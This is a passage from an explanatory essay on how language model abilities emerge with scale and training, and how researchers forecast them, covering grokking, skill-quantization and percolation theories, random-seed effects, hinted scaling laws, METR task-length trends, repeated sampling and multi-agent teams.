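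Models of very different sizes benefited about equally from earlier text, as long as they had at least two layers. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, showed that in a simplified transformer, the training time needed for the circuit to form grows as the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

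### Grokking

Induction heads form early in training, but a network can also improve suddenly long after it seems to have finished learning. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found this with arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the 9,312 possible division problems in a system that wraps around at 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

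The network got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters. On the half of the problems it wasn't trained on, it did little better than guessing until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. In a similar problem, when the network trained on 25 to 30% of the equations, each percentage point removed increased the typical training time by 40 to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% would make training five to eight times as long. With much more data, the network improved on the training problems and the new ones at about the same time.

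Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network was doing. Theirs had one layer and learned to add two numbers, a and b, in a system that wraps around at 113. It turned each number into an angle and added the angles. Its score for a possible answer c was roughly

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the correct answer, every cosine is 1. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 when k is 14, so that term alone barely distinguishes it from the correct one. But if all five terms count equally, it scores about 1.4 in total and the correct answer scores 5.

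Because the researchers knew the method, they could look for it earlier in training. They removed the five terms from the network's output and measured how much worse it did on the training problems. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, this made little difference because the network had memorized the answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the terms hurt performance more and more, though the ordinary test results hardly changed. The network was building the general method, but the memorized answers still interfered on new problems. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, weight decay, a penalty that pushes parameters toward zero, removed the memorized answers, and performance on new problems suddenly improved.

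Most of the internal change therefore happened gradually, before the visible jump. Tracking this change could help spot a new ability early, but the researchers found the five terms by studying a fully trained network. They also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

Steinhardt, a co-author, had cited grokking as one of four precedents from machine learning. But the network stays the same size throughout, so grokking is not evidence that a larger network will gain an ability. It is also not inevitable when a network learns arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic problems like these.

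### Many small jumps and one smooth curve

If models learn skills suddenly, it may seem odd that their average loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation. They assume that predicting text requires a great many separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given skill or lacks it. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. If the kth skill is needed in a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1), a model with the first n skills has a loss of

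L = L_min + B × n^(−α)

where L_min is the loss with every skill and B is a constant. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the model, and the loss follows a power law in size.

For example, suppose that the kth most common skill is needed in 1/(k(k + 1)) of the text, so the first is needed in half of it, the second in a sixth, and the third in a twelfth. Suppose also that each skill takes a million parameters and that lacking a skill adds 1 to the loss wherever it is needed. A network that has learned the n most common skills then has an average loss 1/(n + 1) above the minimum.

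| Parameters | Skills learned | Average loss above the minimum | Loss above the minimum where skill 50 is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 9 | 0.1000 | 1 |
| 49 million | 49 | 0.0200 | 1 |
| 50 million | 50 | 0.0196 | 0 |
| 99 million | 99 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 999 million | 999 | 0.0010 | 0 |

Between the second and third rows, the model gains skill 50, but the average falls by only 2%. A test will show a jump if it depends on a single skill, or on several learned at about the same model size, and steady improvement if it depends on many skills learned at different sizes.

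Michaud and colleagues first checked that this can happen in a real network. They created 500 small puzzles, made some much more common than others, and trained simple networks of different widths on the mixture. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly in order of how common it was, and the average loss followed a power law.

The evidence from language models is weaker. The researchers measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes, which they suggest is because most tokens depend on many skills. The same pattern would appear if there were no separate skills and models improved gradually, and the researchers say the assumption of separate skills is probably their riskiest. They also had only one model of each size, so some of the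 sharp drops could have been due to chance.

Later work has kept parts of the theory and questioned others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) mathematically derives a similar spread of common and rare skills, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to models trained on the same text several times. Repeating text adds no new rare skills, so extra parameters help less when there is little distinct text.

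### When separate facts connect

The theory of separate skills treats each skill as independent, but a network can also infer some facts from others. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, studied this with an invented language of 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. If the training text says that a man walks, that a man is stoic and that a lawyer walks, a network could infer that a man and a lawyer belong to the same class, and therefore that a lawyer can be stoic.

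If we draw a link between every entity and property that occur together in the text, such inferences can spread along the links. With few links there are only small clusters, and most inferences are impossible. As with random networks, a large cluster forms once there are enough links. What plays the part of density is the share of all possible entity-property pairs that the network has seen in training. If the pairs are random, the critical share is about

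1/√(E × K)

where E is the number of entities and K the number of properties. One class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so the critical share is about 0.25%, or roughly 400 of the 162,000 pairs. Each entity then has about 4.5 known properties, and each property leads on to about 0.22 other entities. The product is 1, which is the threshold for a chain reaction too.

The small transformer learned the language in stages. It produced grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it went abruptly from almost never combining subjects, verbs and objects correctly to nearly always doing so, and soon got better at unscrambling sentences. It remained poor at matching entities with descriptive properties for much longer, then improved steadily, reaching 30 to 35%. Memorizing the pairs it had seen could have taken it to 20% at most, so it must have inferred others.

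When Lubana and colleagues added more descriptive properties, this last improvement came later, as their theory predicts. Under the formula, quadrupling the number of properties doubles the number of known pairs required. The improvement after the threshold was gradual, so the experiment supports the prediction about how the threshold moves more than it supports a sudden jump. Scale here means the amount of training text, and training a larger network on the same sentences would not add any pairs.

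### Networks of the same size with different abilities

Training starts from random parameter values and goes through the data in a random order. A number called the random seed fixes both. Because training a large model is expensive, researchers usually train only one of each size, so it is hard to separate the effects of size from luck.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks at each size, changing only the random seed. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, those that mostly succeeded and those that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

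This can make a gradual trend look like a threshold. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing sizes. A researcher who trains one network of each size has a 71% chance of seeing every network up to some size fail and every larger one succeed. The threshold would be real for those four networks, but it could easily fall at a different size in another set.

There was also a minimum size for success. No network with fewer than three layers succeeded, and when the researchers varied the width instead, none with fewer than two attention heads per layer did. One-layer networks were perfect on the lengths they had trained on but failed on longer numbers, however wide they were. The minimum was well below the size at which most networks succeeded. The two groups also remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on loss, so all-or-nothing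 scoring did not create them.

To test larger models without training them from scratch, the researchers took two versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model, replaced the parameters in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, the set of exam questions. When 10% of the mixture was exam questions, the runs of the version with 500 million parameters fell into two groups. One group scored almost zero because the models did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25% or better. The larger model was more reliable, mostly at following the format rather than at knowing the answers. Since the models kept most of their original parameters, the experiment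 doesn't show how much complete training runs would vary.

A larger network can also become more consistent without becoming correct. In another experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Three-layer networks scored around 70% on new sentences. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but a few scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it every time.

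### Finding the right attention pattern

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the internal cause of this luck. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, ten random seeds of each size, and copies called checkpoints that had been saved every 1,000 steps for most of the 143,000 steps of training. They gave the models four simple tasks:

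- finishing a repeated string
- completing a word that had appeared earlier
- continuing a numbered list
- working out that if Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, the next word should be "Mary"

The researchers counted a model as having a skill once it gave the correct next token a higher probability than any other token. On the string task, the smaller models never gained the skill with some random seeds, but the models with 160 and 410 million parameters gained it with all ten. Across the tasks, larger models gained the skills earlier on average and more reliably. Each model's probability for the correct token stayed low and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints, an interval of less than 1% of training. The timing of the rise varied between random seeds.

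The attention patterns changed at the same time. On the string task, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to act like the pair in the copying circuit, one picking out the previous token and the other the token to copy. To test whether such changes caused the new skill, the researchers fed the same text to the last checkpoint without the skill. They replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with those from the next checkpoint and left all the parameters unchanged. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 heads was enough to produce most of the later performance, so the earlier model could already do the rest of the calculation.

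This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, but it does not show that all 16 heads were necessary, because the researchers chose the heads where replacing the patterns helped most on that example. They also tested single examples, because the same model learned different examples of a task at different times, so an average over many examples would rise more gradually than the graphs suggest.

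Baherwani and colleagues then built artificial tasks in which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, the input is a row of 16 zeros and ones, and each output depends on whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, and finding only some of the right positions doesn't help. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network found the positions for another output. When the researchers nudged the attention toward the correct positions, the network learned almost immediately.

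More attention heads helped, even when the total width stayed the same and each head was therefore smaller. The researchers suspect that each head has an independent chance of learning the pattern. If so, and if that chance is 5% during training, at least one head will learn it 34% of the time in a network with eight heads and 81% of the time in a network with 32. The same formula gives the chance of finding a rare song as the number of users grows. But extra size does not always help. A one-layer network learned this task reliably, while networks with eight or 12 layers failed to learn it within 10,000 steps.

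These tasks are all simple, and every Pythia model in the study had fewer than a billion parameters. Nobody has shown that a skill such as writing a working program also depends on a few attention patterns.

### Threshold, room or luck

The percolation model is the closest of these mechanisms to a critical mass of uranium, because it has a threshold like that of a chain reaction. In this model, the amount of text a network has been trained on must reach the threshold. The number of parameters matters only if the network is too small to use the connections.

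A larger network has room for more separate skills, much as longer DNA has room for more information. Each skill becomes possible at its own size, so the network as a whole has no single critical size. An ordinary transformer also needs the room of a second layer to form an induction head, much as a cell needs at least three bases to specify an amino acid. This kind of minimum can be sharp even when nothing multiplies as neutrons do in a chain reaction.

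Once a network is large enough for a skill, extra size often only raises the odds that it will learn the skill during training. The addition experiments and the Pythia models both show this, and the larger Pythia models were also more likely to learn a skill sooner. A small model that lacks a skill may have been large enough to learn it but failed to by chance, so its failure does not prove that the skill needs a larger model.

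Induction heads and the method for adding with angles also come close to meeting Krakauer and colleagues' stricter definition of emergence, which requires a new and simpler organization inside the system. The addition network first memorized 3,831 separate answers, then replaced them with one short formula that also covered the other 8,938. The network stayed the same size throughout, so longer training alone can produce this kind of reorganization.

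## Forecasting new capabilities from smaller models

Before training a large model, a developer can usually estimate its average loss well by fitting a scaling law to smaller models. It is much harder to predict whether the model will solve competition math problems, especially if every smaller model fails at them.

Suppose on each of two tasks, a tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by ten. A model needs 10^23 training operations to succeed half the time on task A and 10^26 on task B.

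| Training compute (operations) | Success on task A | Success on task B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| 10^20 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10^22 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 10^23 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10^24 | 91% | 1% |

If a developer gives a 100-question test to models trained with 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 operations, there is about a 90% chance that all three will score zero on task A. They will almost certainly score zero on task B too. A model trained with 10^23 operations would get half of task A right and almost none of task B, but the smaller models' scores would probably not show this difference, because three zeros are consistent with both a flat line and many rising curves.

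Forecasts from such data can therefore be badly wrong. In one test, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a standard formula to the two smallest models of a family. The formula predicted that the largest model would solve almost 100% of a set of competition math problems, but that model solved 12%.

### Many attempts at each question

One remedy is to measure very small success rates. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had a model answer the same question repeatedly until it got one or two answers right, then divided the number of right answers by the number of attempts. They stopped at around 100,000 attempts, so they could detect success rates as low as about 1 in 100,000.

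They then fitted the formula

success rate = e^(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. It follows from Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for exact-match accuracy if the loss on each token of the answer falls toward zero as a power law. Suppose α is 0.3 and a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. A model ten times as large should succeed 0.3% of the time, one 100 times as large 6%, and one 1,000 times as large 23%.

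Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Before training the largest, they used a formula to forecast its score on a programming test, and the forecast was off by only 0.05%. However, the smaller models included one with 1.5 billion parameters, so the forecast covered only a small increase in size. On some other tasks, performance rose faster than the formula allows, so it would have forecast scores that were too low.

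The method works only where guessing almost never succeeds. On a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses would hide the small models' progress. The method also becomes expensive when each attempt is long. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a British government test of hacking ability costs $3,000 to $5,000 for a leading model, so 100,000 attempts would cost at least $300 million.

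### Training small models for the task

Small models may also succeed at a task after fine-tuning, which is further training on solved examples of that task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that after fine-tuning, scores begin to rise in weaker models than they otherwise would. With more examples, even weaker models benefited.

They started with copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, saved at different stages of training. With only a few examples in the prompt, these copies did little or no better than guessing. The researchers fine-tuned them on different amounts of data and fitted

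E = k × (log D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues checked the forecasts against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters on four tests, and all four came within 0.1 of the true loss. That error can be large in terms of compute, since reducing the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes 2.8 times as much compute in the first section's example of a scaling law. The researchers could forecast about four times the compute ahead on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but only about twice ahead on the other two tests.

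Forecasts can extend to much larger models once scores have started to rise. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models with a thousandth of its compute. Their own method addresses the harder case, in which scores are still flat, and estimates only where the rise begins. They forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. Nobody could check this, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion.

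### Pooling public models

A family of models often has only three to five sizes, too few to reveal the shape of a steep curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pooled 77 public models from 21 families. They could not compare the models by compute alone, because some families are much more capable than others for the same compute.

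The researchers compared the models by benchmark scores instead. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and three combined scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each model family, this score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve relating the combined scores to performance on a harder task.

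In most of their tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then used it to forecast the performance of the other 30. The tests included four of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. The forecasts were accurate, and much better than forecasts from compute alone. With so many models on the graph, the apparent jumps showed up as smooth, steep curves. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024, and the forecasts held up on 20 models released later.

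The method needs some models that do at least slightly better than chance on the task. It also predicts one score from other scores, so to forecast how a model that does not exist yet will perform, someone would first have to forecast its general ability.

### Giving hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues make the questions easier. They tested three kinds of hint:

- **Truncation:** the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution.
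- **Masking:** the prompt includes the whole solution with some of its words hidden at random.
- **Logit mixing:** a stronger model, the teacher, helps to choose each token.

The hint level H measures how much help the model gets. For truncation and masking, H is the share of the solution included in the prompt, from 0 to 1. For logit mixing, both models score every possible next token, and the teacher's score is multiplied by H and added to the smaller model's. In all three cases, H = 0 is the original test.

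Accuracy rises smoothly with H, even for models that score close to zero without a hint. In a family called Delphi, models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations solve almost none of the GSM8K problems without a hint. When the prompt reveals half the words of the solution, every Delphi model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations solves more than 7%.

The researchers fit one formula to all the models and hint levels at once:

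accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B)/(1 + e^(−x))), with x = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, F is a floor for models that have not yet begun to improve, and B and A are the lower and upper limits of an S-shaped curve. Both compute and hints raise x, so a bigger hint can make up for less compute. The researchers found that this trade-off was roughly constant across a family.

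For example, suppose that F and B are 0, A is 1, and x = 2C + 6H − 47.

| Training compute (operations) | No hint | Half hint | Full hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 10^20 | 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| 10^23 | 27% | 88% | 99% |

A researcher who has only the two smaller models can barely distinguish their scores from zero when they get no hint. With a full hint, the models score 5% and 27%, which shows how much a tenfold increase in compute helps. At 10^20 operations, the score rises from 2% without a hint to 27% with a full one, which shows how much the hint helps. These scores determine all three constants in x, and setting H to 0 then gives the correct forecast of 27% for the large model.

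The best real test used the Delphi family, with a small Llama model as the teacher and the solutions in the teacher's prompt. The researchers fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10^20 operations and forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23, a thousand times as much. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%. A standard law fitted to the same models without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

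Random variation in training affected the forecasts here too. The researchers had models from several random seeds at every compute level except the largest, and averaged their results. Over nine forecasts that used different sets of smaller models, the average error was 3.3 points with this averaging and 10.2 points with only the original seed at each level.

For other model families, van Adrichem and colleagues used both truncation and masking, then averaged the two forecasts. They tested these families on competition math and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Across all their tests, including Delphi's, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. With hints, the forecast that had missed by 88 points missed by 3.

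Averaging helped partly because the two methods erred in opposite directions. On long-range forecasts for Delphi, masking gave estimates that were much too low, and truncation gave ones that were much too high. These errors may not cancel as well on another test. The main results also leave out cases where even the largest model scored zero, though the researchers report them in an appendix. Those cases would show a forecaster how often the method predicts an ability that never appears.

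The method requires a known task, so it cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test. It also requires a way to grade the answers, and either worked solutions or a stronger model. Logit mixing also needs a teacher that splits text into the same tokens. Forecasts were poor when the teacher and the model being tested came from the same family. The researchers suggest extending the method to longer tasks by replaying the start of a successful attempt and letting the model finish, but they have not tried this.

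### How often task-level laws fail

These successes cover few tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores followed a simple curve as loss fell. On the rest, scores fell as models grew, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

Results on the same task also sometimes differed between studies. Scores on a test of everyday knowledge followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other ways. On a test about conversations, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training data looked better. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a law found in one setting will hold in another, even for a different version of the same test.

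Some of the failures came from the measurements. One reading test showed no trend in a study whose models were too similar, but it did show one across a wider range of models. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may overcome many of the difficulties. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Small-Scale Experiments* how much careful training matters for finding laws that predict loss. Using models as small as 4 million parameters, they could not see a law when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, but with 256 combinations they found an accurate one. They still warn that small errors grow when the law is extended to much larger models.

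More flexible methods also reduce the error. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast the scores of language models on 66 tasks. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for standard curves. However, it needs results from the first fifth of a training run. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model predicts each token of an expert's solution. Using this measure roughly halved the error of forecasts across an 18-fold increase in compute, again from early in training. A developer could use either method to decide whether to continue a run, but only after paying for part of it.

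### The length of tasks that AI can complete

Other forecasters extrapolate the trend in a broad measure of progress. The best-known example is *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

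METR (2026) reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of a public model at up to 27 hours. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization tasks.

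Horizons become harder to measure as they lengthen, because METR needs tasks that the best models sometimes fail, and a task that takes a person several days is expensive to time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but this would not change the doubling time, because every horizon would be multiplied by the same number.

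Work that requires judgment is even harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real work. Data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* partly support this. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far below what a 27-hour horizon on METR's tests suggests. But the agents had completed only 23% of such tasks in March, and by October they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. At the same success rate, they could therefore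 handle tasks more than twice as long as in March.

### What forecasters got wrong

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it". The public and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult math problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

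Forecasts can fall short because a trend breaks or because a smooth trend is faster than people believe. Revenue adds up the spending of many customers, so the error in forecasting it probably reflects speed more than any single new ability. The FrontierMath result could also fit a smooth trend, although it looks more like a break. If the odds of solving a problem double every two months, a score climbs from 32% to 94% in about ten months. A forecaster who had the right curve but placed it ten months too late would have missed by 62 points.

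The time horizons suggest that progress sped up. Extending the seven-month doubling from March 2025 would have given a horizon of about 7 hours in November 2026, roughly a quarter of METR's figure. The tasks had changed, so the comparison is rough. Epoch AI, a research group, also found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which suits reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in other fields.

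Another METR study, of Anthropic, found that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though with great uncertainty. A forecast based only on compute would have missed the speedup. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

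On this evidence, forecasters mostly underestimated the speed of progress and did not foresee that it would increase. Most of the errors can be explained without assuming that an ability appeared suddenly. However, Todd's review covers a short period and the forecasts all concern the same industry, so the errors may share a few causes.

### Steinhardt's bet and his five-year test

In 2022 Steinhardt offered to bet on further transitions, but he did not say what would count as one. If a gradual change counts, as it does in his definition of emergence, he would have won easily. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time backward from March 2025 gives a horizon of about a minute and a half in January 2022. Models can now complete many software tasks that take a skilled person a full day. The horizon has grown about a thousandfold, and a developer can now hand over a whole job instead of asking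 for a few lines of code.

His case is weaker if only sudden changes caused by scale count, because task length grew quickly but fairly smoothly, and new training methods contributed along with larger models. He was right that AI would soon do new kinds of work, but only partly right that extending trends would not reveal such changes. Extending METR's trend in early 2025 would have correctly predicted that models would soon complete much longer tasks, though it would have put the date too late.

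Steinhardt also set a five-year test of whether machine learning could become a science, and the five years are not yet over. Researchers can already predict average loss well and have explained some of the early disagreements about it, but they have been less successful at predicting particular abilities. Hinted scaling laws can forecast performance on a known benchmark across a thousandfold increase in compute, but van Adrichem and colleagues tested them on models that already existed. A stricter test would be to publish forecasts for many abilities before training a much larger model, including some abilities the forecasters expect it to lack.

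## What running many copies of a model adds

A developer can also get more from a model without enlarging it, by running it many times on the same problem. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the problem at least once is 63% in 1,000 attempts and 99.995% in 10,000. For k attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula that gave the chance of finding a rare song among N users. Unlike a Napster user, who recognized the song she wanted, the developer also needs a way to pick out a correct solution from the attempts.

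### Repeated attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at math and programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs and requests, they allowed up to 250 attempts. The fourth column of the table gives the share the formula would predict if all the problems in a test were equally hard.

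| Model and test | Solved in one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if equally hard | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 5 | 58% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 250 | 100% | 56% |
| Pythia (160 million parameters), competition math | 0.27% | 10,000 | 100% | 57% |
| Gemma (2 billion parameters), programming contests | 0.02% | 10,000 | 86% | 7.1% |

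The gains from running many copies of a model are large but much smaller than predicted, because a model solves the easy problems in its first few attempts and has very little chance of solving some of the others.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how differences in difficulty between problems affect the failure rate. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Averaged over a test, however, the failure rate often falls more slowly, as a power law. Suppose the problems' values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. For a problem with p = 0.5, the chance that all ten attempts fail is less than 1 in 1,000,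 so nearly all the remaining failures come from the hardest problems. The paper proves that the average follows a power law only if the test has enough of these very hard problems, and it reports such a group among 128 math problems given to Pythia models.

Extra attempts can sometimes replace a better model. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per problem by DeepSeek-Coder-V2 cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the problems. One attempt per problem by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, cost $51 and solved 26.7%. But no Pythia model solved any programming-contest problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code.

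### Recognizing a correct answer

A programmer can run a program on test cases, and a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, can confirm a formal proof. Ordinary math problems lack such checks, so Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer and having another model score the answers. With 100 attempts by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, at least one answer was correct on 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 attempts this rose to 98.4%. Over the same range, the share of problems for which the best method chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. If 1% of a model's answers to a problem are correct and 30% give the same wrong number, more attempts only make that wrong number more likely to be the most common answer.

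An imperfect checker has a similar effect. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in 100. Among 1,000 attempts, it will accept about one correct answer and ten wrong ones, and more attempts will not improve that ratio. Software tests make mistakes too. On 11% of SWE-bench Lite problems, they sometimes gave different results for the same solution.

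Many copies of a model that almost always fails at a problem can together almost always solve it, if a reliable checker picks out the correct answers. This counts as emergence in the same sense as the wider choice of songs on Napster, though the model does not change.

### Dividing a task among agents

Copies of a model can make repeated attempts at a task without communicating. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as web search and choosing its next step based on the results. Several agents can split a task and message each other, which may help or hinder the work.

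Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested four kinds of team:

- agents that worked separately, with their answers simply joined together at the end
- agents that reported to a coordinator
- agents that debated with one another
- agents that had a coordinator and could also talk among themselves

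The table compares a single agent with a team under a coordinator. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same limit on the total text it could generate.

| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3% |
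| Computer tasks by typed command | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft, a building game | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50% |

The other kinds of team also did better than a single agent on financial analysis and worse on Minecraft planning, where teams whose agents worked separately did 70% worse. Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

In financial analysis, one agent could read a company's filings while another followed news about regulation and a third studied the company's operations. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team divided this task, with one agent handling the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Separate agents for the recipe and inventory were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe was instant and every agent could already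 see the inventory. The agents' messages to each other took up text they could have used for reasoning.

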